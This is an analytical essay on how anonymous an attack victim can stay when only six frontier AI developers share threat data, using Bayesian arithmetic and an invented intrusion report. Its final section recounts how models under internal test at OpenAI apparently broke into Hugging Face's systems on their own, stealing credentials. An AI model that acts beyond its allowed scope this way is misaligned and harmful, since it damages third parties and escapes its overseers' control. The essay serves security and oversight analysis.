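# Anonymity and candour when only a few frontier AI developers share threat data

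## The six firms that share threat data and what they exchange

Companies that defend computer networks have long shared information about the attacks they see, and developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to do the same. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange information about attacks, flaws and dangerous model capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit they fund. The exchange is voluntary and private. It is useful to the extent that members are candid, meaning they report early, give the details others need, and include their own failures.

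Suppose one member finds that an intruder has reached the storage that holds its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The member reports the break-in, and the other five receive the report without its name. Their security staff ask which company it was. Each can rule out their own firm, which leaves five, and a detail about the storage system or the date may rule out others. The attacked member could foresee this before reporting, and it could have written less, waited, or kept quiet.

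The victim is the organisation that was attacked, the source is the one that reports the attack, and a recipient is one that receives the report. In this example the victim and the source are the same company, but that will not always be the case among these six firms.

### Why firms share threat data

Attackers reuse their tools. A group that breaks into one AI developer has probably rented servers, registered web domains and written or bought malicious programs, and it has good reason to use them against the next one. Each of these tools leaves an indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an attack that others can search for. Examples include the network address that received the stolen data and the fingerprint of a malicious file (a short string computed from the file's contents, which changes if the file does).

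For example, analysts at one firm might notice a storage server sending data to an unfamiliar address at night and pass the address on. A second firm then searches the past few months of its own connection logs for it. If the address isn't there, the search has taken a few minutes and the firm can block the address in advance. If it is there, the firm has found an intruder it had missed.

But indicators go stale quickly. An attacker can rent a new address in minutes, and a trivial change to a program gives it a new fingerprint. So recipients also want to know how the intruder got in, whose account they used, how long they stayed, what they were looking for, and which alarm failed to go off. These details are harder for an attacker to change, but they also describe a particular company's network during a breach. De-identification, the removal of names and identifying details before a report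 is passed on, therefore tends to remove some of what made the report useful.

The incentives are also lopsided. The source of a report already knows what happened to it, so the immediate benefit goes to the recipients, and the source gains only if they later share reports of their own. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) that sharing depends heavily on trust and that its value "erodes quickly" once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

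### From the 2023 mandate to the 2025 agreement

The arrangement grew out of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to set up or join a forum that could, among other things, help them share information about attempts to get round their models' safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum the same month. In their launch statement, published by Anthropic (2023), they promised "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others. They also said they would follow cybersecurity's practice of responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before making it public. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024.

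The sharing agreement took until March 2025, twenty months after the launch. The Frontier Model Forum said in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had spent the previous year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define the scope and set up legal protections. Meanwhile, it had tried something easier, briefing researchers at other firms on material that members were already making public: several jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) from Anthropic, and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. These briefings didn't require anonymity because the published material named its source.

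All six members signed. The agreement covers three categories of information, and only members receive it:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended working. The FMF's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in training data.
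- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Here the examples are possible threat actors, attack vectors (the routes an attacker takes) and cyber-threat indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

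Candour is harder in some of these categories than in others. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models, so a firm that reports one is admitting to a weakness that others probably share. The same is largely true of a dangerous capability, which competing models tend to acquire within months of each other. A firm that reports a break-in, however, is admitting to something that happened to it alone.

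The FMF's examples under "threats" also all describe the attacker: who it may be, how it gets in and what traces it leaves. A member could share all of this without disclosing that the attack had succeeded or what the intruder took. The public descriptions don't make clear whether the agreement calls for more. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still listed the same three categories and examples after the May 2026 brief came out.

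Members also accept limits on how they use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. A recipient may improve its threat detection (which includes building profiles of threat actors), strengthen its monitoring, check its own systems for the same vulnerability and add countermeasures to its incident plans. It may also use the information to evaluate models, improve defences against known attack methods, and develop models more safely, for instance by generating synthetic training data that closes a known safety gap. Finally, it may use the information for safety research and to draft internal safety policy. Restrictions such as "for safety and security purposes only" recur throughout the list, so a sales team would not be permitted to tell a customer about a rival's break-in.

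These limits on use give some protection against a report being exploited, but very little against an analyst recognising which company it describes. An analyst who recognises the company has broken none of the listed rules and cannot forget its identity afterwards.

The FMF, which maintains the channel, answers to the firms that send and receive the data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

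### What the members say they have shared

The first public account came in February 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", and that this had supported their work on safety and security. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests to a model that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose in biology or cybersecurity. These resources included datasets for evaluating models and guidance on what models should output.

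In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no examples, and neither the brief nor the earlier account contains any figures.

The specific examples the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gives concern the behaviour of models. Besides the jailbreak repositories and the work on dual-use prompts, it has produced a framework for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, for which Amazon says there had been no "agreed-upon methodology". This work is useful, but it is weak evidence about whether members report intrusions into their own systems. A firm looks diligent when it shares jailbreaks but has much more to explain if it reports an intruder in its model storage. Neither account shows that any member has made such a report.

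The group has not grown. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) counted the same six members and said that all of them were party to the sharing agreement (Meserole, 2026). The FMF's *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, records no new member after Amazon and Meta. In February the FMF said that it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the sharing model. The publications page mentions no launch, though a pilot could have begun without an announcement.

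xAI and Nvidia are obvious candidates to join the threat-data sharing, though neither belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that both were among six US companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which are FMF members, did not sign. Full membership is unlikely to become common. The FMF's *Membership* criteria require a firm to prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which only a handful of companies in the world could do. A firm must also publish guidelines for managing the models' risks, have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and commit money for at least three years.

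### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum devotes most of its May brief to distinguishing "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", which people often use interchangeably. The case of the intruder in the model storage shows why the difference matters.

Incident response is the work the victim's technical, legal and security teams do in the first hours to shut the intruder out, find out what it touched and get systems running again. They may bring in forensic consultants or, if the case is serious, a government agency. Incident reporting is one-way disclosure from a company to an authority for oversight. The victim must report, usually within a set time, if the event meets a definition in a law, regulation or order, and a company may also report voluntarily. Information sharing, in the FMF's sense, is a continuing exchange in several directions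 among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that everyone can learn and prevent the next attack.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) places itself in the last of these activities. In slides for a workshop held two days after the brief at the US standards institute NIST, it stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

This scheme does not fit a real break-in well. The FMF describes sharing as generally proactive, done in anticipation of future risks, whereas a report of an intrusion responds to an event, and the same facts may be going to a regulator that week. The brief mostly addresses less severe events. It argues that near-misses and early warning signs that fall short of the threshold for a formal report belong in voluntary channels, and it warns against designs in which sharing triggers a duty to report. Several channels therefore cover serious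 intrusions, where other developers have the most to learn and the victim has the most to lose, but none is well suited to them.

The number of channels may rise. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that three of the six members want to launch a self-regulatory body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Its standards would cover safety incident reporting, among other things. Those three would then have obligations to a second industry body that the other three would not share unless they joined.

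### When the source is not the victim

The six firms compete, but they also supply and invest in one another. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and both supply computing power to train and run its models. In November 2025, Microsoft also agreed to invest in Anthropic and sell it cloud capacity, while OpenAI signed a large multi-year contract with Amazon's cloud business.

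The cloud contracts matter most for threat sharing. Depending on the service, a cloud provider can see sign-ins to a customer's account, requests to its storage and unusual volumes of outgoing traffic, so it may notice an intruder before the customer does. Amazon could then report an intrusion at Anthropic, and Microsoft could report one at OpenAI.

The victim weighing the risk of being recognised is therefore not the only one who decides how much to say, because another company holds some of the evidence and may have its own reasons to share it, for example because the same intruder is trying other customers. Removing the source's name from such a report does not hide the victim's identity. Even if the victim's name is removed too, the recipients know roughly who rents computers from whom and may still work out which company was attacked. Cloud contracts normally oblige the provider to keep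 customers' affairs confidential, which may stop many reports of this kind, but the FMF has not explained how its agreement treats information one member holds about another.

The ties also make it unclear who counts as a recipient. The May brief lists "Google DeepMind" as a member, where other FMF documents list "Google", and describes bringing together the teams that work directly on the risks. A report might stay with such a team, or it might also reach the same company's cloud division, which has the victim as a customer, or the people who manage the company's investment in the victim. Anthropic would presumably care which of these groups saw its reports.

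### What is not public

The FMF has not published the agreement. Outsiders know its categories and permitted uses from summaries, which omit the terms most relevant to anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a report carries the source's name when it reaches the other members, whether FMF staff know the name and withhold it, or whether a member can choose. The phrase "secure, confidential exchange" in the February update would be accurate whether all members sign their reports or none do.

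The FMF also has not said how many of the reports shared through the channel concerned jailbreaks, attempted intrusions or successful intrusions. Nor does it say whether "security vulnerability" means a hole in a member's network or a defect in a model. Both of its published accounts would be accurate even if the members had exchanged thousands of jailbreaks, a few network addresses from failed attacks and no accounts of successful break-ins.

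## How much anonymity a group of six can give

If the FMF removes the victim's name from a report before other members see it, the protection depends on how many companies the report could still be about. Privacy researchers call that group the anonymity set. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, call a subject anonymous if an observer trying to break its anonymity "cannot sufficiently identify" it within the set. The word "sufficiently" allows for degrees of anonymity. A recipient who sees a 30% chance that a certain rival was the victim has not identified anyone, but at 95% the rival has little anonymity left.

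The anonymity set depends on what the observer already knows, so one report can have several sets. A journalist who learns that some FMF member had a break-in has six candidates. A member that knows it wasn't the victim has five, and the victim has one. Pfitzmann and Hansen also assume that observers don't forget, so the set for a given event can shrink over time but not grow. For a set of fixed size, anonymity is strongest when every candidate is equally likely.

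The framework deliberately ignores anything an observer could learn from a message's content. In a threat report, most of the clues are in the content, so five equally likely candidates is the best a victim can normally hope for.

### Victim, source and outsiders

A report can protect the victim, the source, or the membership as a whole, and people often confuse these protections. The victim is anonymous if recipients can't tell who was attacked, and the source is anonymous if they can't tell who wrote the report. Confidentiality towards outsiders means the report stays among the members, whatever they can work out from it. Named sharing offers this confidentiality but no anonymity.

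Rules about who may read a report provide only confidentiality. Sweeney (2002) points out in *k-Anonymity* that access controls in computer security check whether a recipient is authorised to receive data, but do not stop that recipient from drawing inferences from it. The FMF's closed membership, like its limits on use, therefore does not stop members from drawing inferences from the reports they receive.

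When a company reports its own break-in, anyone who identifies the source of the report has also identified the victim. But if another company reports it, the set of companies that could be the source can differ from the set that could be the victim.

### How a few details single out one candidate

Sweeney showed how little detail it takes to identify someone. A Massachusetts agency had released medical data on about 135,000 state employees and their families, without names, believing the data were anonymous. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. Six people on the list shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. Anyone with these three facts could find his medical records. Weld's date of birth alone narrowed the list to six people, and an FMF member is already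 one of six before its report gives any details.

Attributes like these, which identify someone when combined with outside data, form a quasi-identifier. Sweeney's remedy is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifying values in a released table to occur at least k times, so that nobody can narrow a match to fewer than k rows. The publisher usually achieves this by making values coarser, for instance by giving a year of birth instead of a date.

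A threat report is a single record, so a closer match is Sweeney's related idea of k-map, which requires the released details to fit at least k entities in the outside world. Each recipient can rule itself out, so among six members k can't exceed five, and it reaches five only if the details fit every other member. The victim filing the report would also find k hard to check, because, as Sweeney notes, whoever releases data usually can't know what outside information the recipients hold. It would have to guess what five rivals know about its suppliers, systems and recent outages.

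Reporting in instalments makes this harder. Sweeney shows that joining two tables on a shared column can single people out even if each table is k-anonymous. An early alert might give the attacker's network address and a rough date, and a follow-up might give the same address and the type of storage system. A recipient can then match the two reports by address.

This kind of detective work used to take time and skill. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a paper on re-identifying people in interviews that Anthropic released, points out that open-ended answers contain many details that act as quasi-identifiers. A written account of an intrusion would too. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an evaluation of how AI agents draw such inferences, tested a standing instruction not to link anonymous records to identified ones as a safeguard. But FMF members run their own models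 and write their own instructions, so such a safeguard would depend on the recipient's goodwill.

### The arithmetic of clues

A recipient that knows only that it was not the victim gives each of the other five members a 20% chance of being the victim. Suppose the report contains a clue, a detail that fits one company better than the rest. The detail would appear with probability 0.9 if that company was the victim, and with probability 0.2 if any one of the other four was.

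Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Here it multiplies the odds on the suspected company by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 4, so one clue moves them to 4.5 to 4, which is a probability of 53%. A second clue pointing the same way gives 84% and a third gives 96%. In general, for n candidates and m clues, where p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the probability that the suspected company is the victim is

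P = pᵐ / (pᵐ + (n − 1) × qᵐ)

| Candidates | No clues | One clue | Two clues | Three clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 53% | 84% | 96% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 69% | 91% |
| 20 | 5% | 19% | 52% | 83% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 17% | 48% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |

With 5,000 candidates, the probability assigned to the victim is about 2% after the same three clues, but it passes 50% at the sixth clue and 95% at the eighth. Having a thousand times as many candidates protects the victim for roughly five more clues.

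The formula assumes that the candidates start out equally likely and that the clues are independent, but the clues often aren't. If one detail reveals the victim's cloud provider and another names a storage product that only this provider sells, the second adds no information, and the probability stays at 53% instead of rising to 84%. The table also assumes that all the clues point to the same company. If two point to one company and a third points equally strongly to another, the probability for the first company is still 73%.

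The values 0.9 and 0.2 are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements for AI developers, and the result depends heavily on the second. If each clue would appear with probability 0.5 when another member was the victim, three clues would give 59% instead of 96%. For a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, the two values may be nearly equal, and the report would then reveal almost nothing about its source. Other reports about models are more likely to reveal their source. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a proposal for how developers should report risks, warns that readers may infer who the developer is from the evaluations it ran.

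A victim that wants to lower these numbers can leave out true details or add false ones. A false detail in a threat report could send five security teams looking for the wrong thing. Pfitzmann and Hansen observe that, without false information, the only general strategy is to reveal less, because all correct data help to identify someone. Leaving out details makes the report less useful.

### Exposure by denial

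Recipients can also narrow the list of possible victims without studying the report. Each time a member truthfully says "it was not us", the list shrinks by one. A recipient that has already ruled itself out starts with five candidates, each with a 20% chance of being the victim. Successive denials raise that chance to 25%, 33% and then 50% for each remaining company. The fourth denial identifies the victim, even if the victim has said nothing.

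Denials from other members make a clue more revealing. If one clue points to the victim with 53% probability, successive denials raise this to 60%, 69%, 82% and finally 100%. An outsider with no inside knowledge needs five denials instead of four to reach 100%.

Companies can make these denials without intending any harm. For example, a large customer hears a rumour of a break-in at an AI developer and asks its own supplier, which truthfully says it was not the victim. This reassures the customer and has almost no downside for the supplier, but it makes the unnamed victim easier to identify. The denial is hard to object to because the supplier has only disclosed a fact about itself, and a rule against passing on the content of reports might not cover it.

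### Does silence unravel?

A well-known argument in economics suggests that other members won't stay silent along with the victim. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits it to several papers published between 1978 and 1981, including one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. In the argument, sellers can choose whether to disclose the quality of their goods. The seller with the best goods discloses, because buyers would otherwise take them for average. This lowers the average quality among the silent sellers, so the next best now has a reason to disclose. The process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its goods are the worst.

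The argument carries over to break-ins if "we were not the victim" takes the place of high quality. It then needs five premises:

- Every company knows whether it was the victim.
- Companies that were not the victim can deny it and be believed, while the victim can't.
- A denial costs nothing.
- A company gains when others stop suspecting it.
- Observers treat silence as a sign of guilt.

If all of these premises hold, the chance that the first company to speak is the victim drops from 20% to zero, and the chance for each of the others rises to 25%, which gives them more reason to speak. This continues until only the victim has not spoken. The fourth premise is reasonably safe, but the others are questionable.

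A company may not know whether an intruder got in. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts Dye's 1985 result that disclosure stays partial if some sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, because sellers of poor goods can hide among them. Similarly, an AI developer that is still searching its logs can't honestly deny a break-in, and its silence gives the victim cover. If the other members all deny a break-in, a guess at the victim has a 50% chance of being right with one such company and a 33% chance with two. This cover is temporary, because a good threat report contains the indicators other members need to search for the same intruder, which helps them get to where they can deny a break-in too.

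A company also cannot prove that it was not broken into. Its denial is believable mainly because a lie would damage the company if it came out. Suppose recipients think a victim would lie one time in ten. Four denials then raise the probability that the company yet to answer is the victim to 71%, not 100%. This doubt helps the victim somewhat, but recipients would still strongly suspect it.

A company that denies this incident will face the same question about the next one, and if it stays silent then, its silence will look like an admission. That is a good reason to refuse to answer from the start, but a sales team with a worried customer on the phone will probably not give much weight to such a distant problem.

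The premise that receivers are suspicious of silence holds up worst in experiments. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders decide whether to reveal private information to receivers. The senders disclosed good news but withheld bad news, though under complete unraveling they would have disclosed nearly all of it. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review focused on healthcare, education and finance, also report that unraveling often does not occur in practice.

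This evidence is mostly about consumers, who may know little about the sellers. The recipients of an FMF report are professionals at five rival companies, and they often learn later what happened in earlier incidents. This gives them something close to the repeated feedback that many of the experimental subjects lacked. Customers and journalists may well infer less from silence. The unraveling argument is therefore probably more accurate inside the group than outside it.

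### A rule of never confirming or denying

Members could try to stop the process by agreeing never to confirm or deny that they were the victim of a reported attack. The rule only works if companies also follow it when they were not the victim, even if a truthful denial would reassure an important customer.

Members have some reason to keep an agreement not to deny being the victim, since any of them could be the next one. In a group of six, the others would notice a public denial, and they could complain or share less with the member that issued it. But they couldn't see a private reassurance to a customer. The agreement also couldn't stop a member from answering a regulator or court that has the power to demand an answer. The rule would probably hold between the members' security teams, who can do their work without asking who was attacked. It would probably fail with large customers, and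 those conversations can leak.

The rule still helps if only some members follow it. If two other members stay silent along with the victim, a recipient with no clues has at most a 33% chance of guessing which of the three it was. But the members would need to adopt the rule before an incident, because a company that suddenly stops answering questions it used to answer reveals that it was the victim.

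The rule doesn't limit what a report reveals. Three clues like those in the example identify the victim with 96% probability even if every member stays silent. The rule is most useful for short reports with few distinctive details, where denials are the main threat to anonymity.

### Several victims, other sources and likely suspects

An intruder may break into several members at once. If recipients know that two of the other five were victims, each of the five starts with a 40% chance of being one, and three denials expose both. Each victim is under more suspicion than a lone victim would be, but the two can issue a joint report that includes only what their cases have in common. If nobody knows how many victims there are, one company's denial reveals less about the others. A recipient that finds the same intruder in its own logs learns that it is a victim too, and then has its own reasons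 to avoid the subject.

When the source is a company other than the victim, the victim also reads the report, will usually recognise itself, and will want to know who sent it. Anthropic, for instance, would have three obvious suspects: its cloud suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the other recipients suspect that a cloud provider sent the report, they can look for the victim among its customers. Cryptographic methods can hide who sent a report, but they don't remove these clues from the text.

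Candidates also rarely start out equally likely. Suppose recipients think one company has a 50% chance of being the victim before they read anything, perhaps because it had a break-in last year. One clue that fits the company raises this to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. A company with a 5% chance starts with as much anonymity as one of twenty equally likely candidates, and two clues raise its chance only to 52%.

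Admitting more members doesn't necessarily help a likely suspect. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that a group can look well protected on average while one or two of its members have almost no anonymity. If everyone puts half of their suspicion on one company, new members only divide up the other half. The likely suspect also attracts suspicion when it is innocent, so it has an especially strong reason to issue denials, which expose someone else.

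### What more members would change

Several groups want to share threat data more widely. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls on the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC for frontier developers, data center operators and national security agencies. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the Nvidia-backed Open Secure AI Alliance is planning its own exchange. Information systems research by Vance, Lowry and Wilson offers some support for a larger pool. *Using trust and anonymity to expand the use of anonymizing systems* argues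 that systems that hide who contributed security data become more valuable as more organisations take part.

The group would have to grow much larger for size alone to hide the victim. With three clues, it takes 93 initially equally likely candidates to bring the probability assigned to the victim below 50%, and 366 to bring it back to 20%, where it was before the report. Each further clue multiplies the required number by about 4.5. Far fewer companies than that could meet the FMF's membership criteria. If the FMF doubled to twelve members, each recipient would have eleven candidates, and three clues would still identify the victim with 90% probability.

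Similarity between members has a larger effect. Suppose the six were alike enough that each clue would appear with probability 0.6, instead of 0.2, when another member was the victim. After three clues, the probability assigned to the true victim would then be 46% in the present group and 25% in a group of twelve. To keep it below 50% in the present group, each clue must have at least a 0.57 probability of appearing when another member was the victim.

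Companies that don't resemble the victim add very little anonymity. Suppose a hundred companies join, all as likely to be attacked as the original six. If they are as similar to the victim as the existing members are, three clues let a reader identify the victim with 47% probability. If the same details would appear in a report about one of them with a probability of only 0.02, that figure stays at 96%. A data center operator could plausibly be the victim when someone steals model weights from rented servers, but not when the intruder went after a developer's unreleased training code. The ISAC that *AI Integrity* proposes would therefore protect victims' anonymity in some reports and hardly at all in others.

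Adding members also increases the risk of exposure, because each new recipient has its own knowledge of the industry, which could help it identify a source, and its own staff, who might leak. If recipients know when a member joined, that member provides no cover for incidents that happened earlier.

A source can choose which facts to include in a report, even though it can't make its company more like its rivals. "Cloud storage" fits all six members, while the name of a particular storage product may fit only two. Using the broader term makes it more likely that the same words would have appeared in a report about another member, without the group having to grow. But it makes the report less useful if the other members needed the product's name to find the same weakness in their own systems.

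## What each detail in an intrusion report gives away

Almost every line of a threat report involves a choice between a general term, such as "cloud storage", and a specific one, such as a product's name. The following invented report shows what is lost with each choice. It comes from an FMF member whose model storage an intruder has reached, so the victim is also the source. All the names are made up, and the two network addresses come from ranges reserved for examples.

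| Field | Full | Partly redacted | Heavily redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker addresses | 203.0.113.47 (sign-ins); 198.51.100.22 (received the files) | Same | Same |
| Malware fingerprint | 9f3c…e71a, a program that copies files in small batches | Same | 9f3c…e71a |
| Entry route | Sign-in token with no expiry date, stolen from the laptop of a contractor from Dunmere Labs | Sign-in token with no expiry date, stolen from an outside contractor's laptop | Stolen credentials |
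| Supplier involved | Quillstone, whose backup account could read every file in the store | A backup tool whose account could read every file in the store | Removed |
| Dates | First sign-in 3 March, 02:10 UTC; found 19 March, when the store went down | March; unnoticed for over two weeks | "Earlier this year" |
| System reached | Weight store for a training run on Orrin-3 chips; copying stayed below the alarm limit of 50 GB an hour | Weight store for a model in training; copying stayed below an hourly alarm limit | Internal storage |
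| Apparent aim | Steal "Larkspur", an unreleased coding model; took 310 GB of 2 TB | Steal an unreleased model; took part of it | Theft of data |

The full version is what the victim's security team would tell a trusted colleague. In the partly redacted version, the team has replaced the revealing details with broader ones. The heavily redacted version is roughly what a cautious lawyer might approve. Each recipient starts with five candidates for the victim.

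### Field by field

The addresses and the fingerprint belong to the attacker, so they normally don't rule out any of the five candidates. Recipients can search for both and block them the same day. But attackers often register a web domain that imitates the victim's sign-in page, and the domain usually contains the victim's name. A recipient can also look up a fingerprint in a public malware database, which may show when and from which country someone uploaded the file. Those details are a clue to the victim's identity if its own staff uploaded the file.

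Recipients can use the entry route to check their own systems. A sign-in token is a string of characters that proves its holder has already signed in. Recipients can list the tokens their contractors hold, cancel those that never expire, and look for sign-ins from unfamiliar places. All six members presumably use outside contractors, so these details don't narrow down which member sent the report. Naming Dunmere Labs would narrow it down to Dunmere's clients, but those clients need the name most urgently because the thief may have stolen from other Dunmere staff too.

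Naming Quillstone raises the same problem. Suppose u of the six members use Quillstone and everyone knows which ones. Naming it helps the other u − 1 users fix their own systems, and leaves each of them with u − 1 possible victims. If all six use it, the name helps five recipients and doesn't narrow down who the victim is. If only two do, it helps one recipient, which then knows who the victim is. If the victim is the only user, the name helps no other member and identifies the victim to everyone.

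So anonymity makes a report less useful only in some cases. A weakness that all members share is both the most useful and the safest to report. A weakness that only the victim has is of little use to the others, and the victim can usually leave it out. The trade-off is sharpest for products that two or three members use. Members can often find out who uses what, since suppliers advertise their customers and job adverts name the software applicants should know.

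Defenders need to know only roughly when an intrusion happened. A computer does the searching, so a recipient can check all of March for an attacker's address almost as easily as one night. A rough date still tells it how far back to look, which matters most if it deletes old logs after a few months. An exact date, however, could identify the victim. If customers noticed an outage at one developer on 19 March, a report giving that date would leave only one candidate. Even if the date is removed, a report that arrives on 21 March will make recipients think of the outage two days earlier. The victim could wait a month before reporting, but by then the attacker may have moved to new addresses.

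The description of the system contains the most useful lesson in the report. An intruder who copies just under 50 GB an hour can take nearly 1.2 TB a day without setting off the alarm, and the whole 2 TB model in a little over 40 hours. Recipients can respond by adding a daily limit to the hourly one, and they don't need to know about the Orrin-3 chips to do that. If two of the five candidates train on those chips and two use Quillstone, but only one does both, then either detail alone leaves two candidates, while both together identify the victim.

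Recipients who know that the intruders wanted model weights can watch their own weights before, say, their customer records. Describing the target as "an unreleased model" is enough for that, and the description fits every member. A codename could identify the company because it may have leaked to the press. The file size could also identify it, because at two bytes per weight, 2 TB is about a trillion weights, which may fit only one or two companies' models.

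### What the redacted versions still allow

With the partly redacted version, recipients can search for the intruder, cancel risky tokens, restrict what their backup tools can read and add a daily limit to their copying alarms. On the assumptions above, all five candidates remain. Quillstone's other customers, however, have to check every backup tool they own because they don't know which one failed. The victim could spare them some of that work by telling Quillstone privately, so that Quillstone can warn its customers without saying who found the problem. Recipients might still connect the warning with the report if the two arrive in the same week.

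The heavily redacted version lets recipients search and block, but only for as long as the attacker keeps using the same addresses and file. A recipient that finds no match learns almost nothing about what to fix. This version protects the victim's anonymity no better than the partly redacted one, since both leave five possible victims.

The details worth keeping are the attacker's traces, the kind of token, the backup account's excessive permissions, the slow copying and the length of time the intruder went unnoticed. The codename, chip, file size and clock times can be removed without losing much useful information. Supplier and contractor names need case-by-case decisions. Real incidents will sometimes be harder to redact, because the central weakness may be unusual enough to identify the developer.

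### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. For about a week, each company held part of the evidence without knowing that the other had the rest.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. Its timeline, dated 27 July and quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 9 to 13 July. The earliest actions took place on other companies' machines. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own systems to 11–13 July.

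The date Hugging Face detected the intrusion is less clear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which points to 12 or 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to 11 July. The dates may differ because of what each source counts as detection. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them at the time.

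The 16 July notice named Hugging Face as the victim and attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, apparently built on a tool for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used, but had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

The next day, 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. That date comes from OpenAI's technical report, the most specific of three differing accounts. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, lists the inquiry under 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face until 20 July, which may refer to the first contact about OpenAI's own role.

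Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, after which OpenAI's on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged more odd activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but still saw no link with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored in an account at an outside service, which the company calls only "Organization 1". They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the break-in.

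The credentials, server name and storage account linked the two halves of the event, which general descriptions had failed to do. OpenAI's staff knew the outline of the break-in by 17 July but did not recognise their own models in it. Even after the match, the companies' public accounts differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had described "a materially different attack path". Hugging Face's account began with a malicious dataset, while OpenAI's began inside its own test environment. An analyst who received both accounts without names might well have filed them as two incidents.

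An early report may lack the detail needed for a match because the victim hasn't found it yet. On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that it had an incident to match. It could have used the server name to work out where to look, but Hugging Face may not have found the name by then. The intruder had encoded its traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

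A redactor would probably have removed two of the three details. The credentials belonged to Hugging Face and would have identified it. The server name was an attacker address, which is normally safe to share, but this one contained an AI developer's name, so anyone deleting company names would have deleted it too. The storage account identified neither company. Like the addresses in the invented report, it could have stayed in even a heavily redacted version, and OpenAI could have matched it once it found the account in its own investigation.

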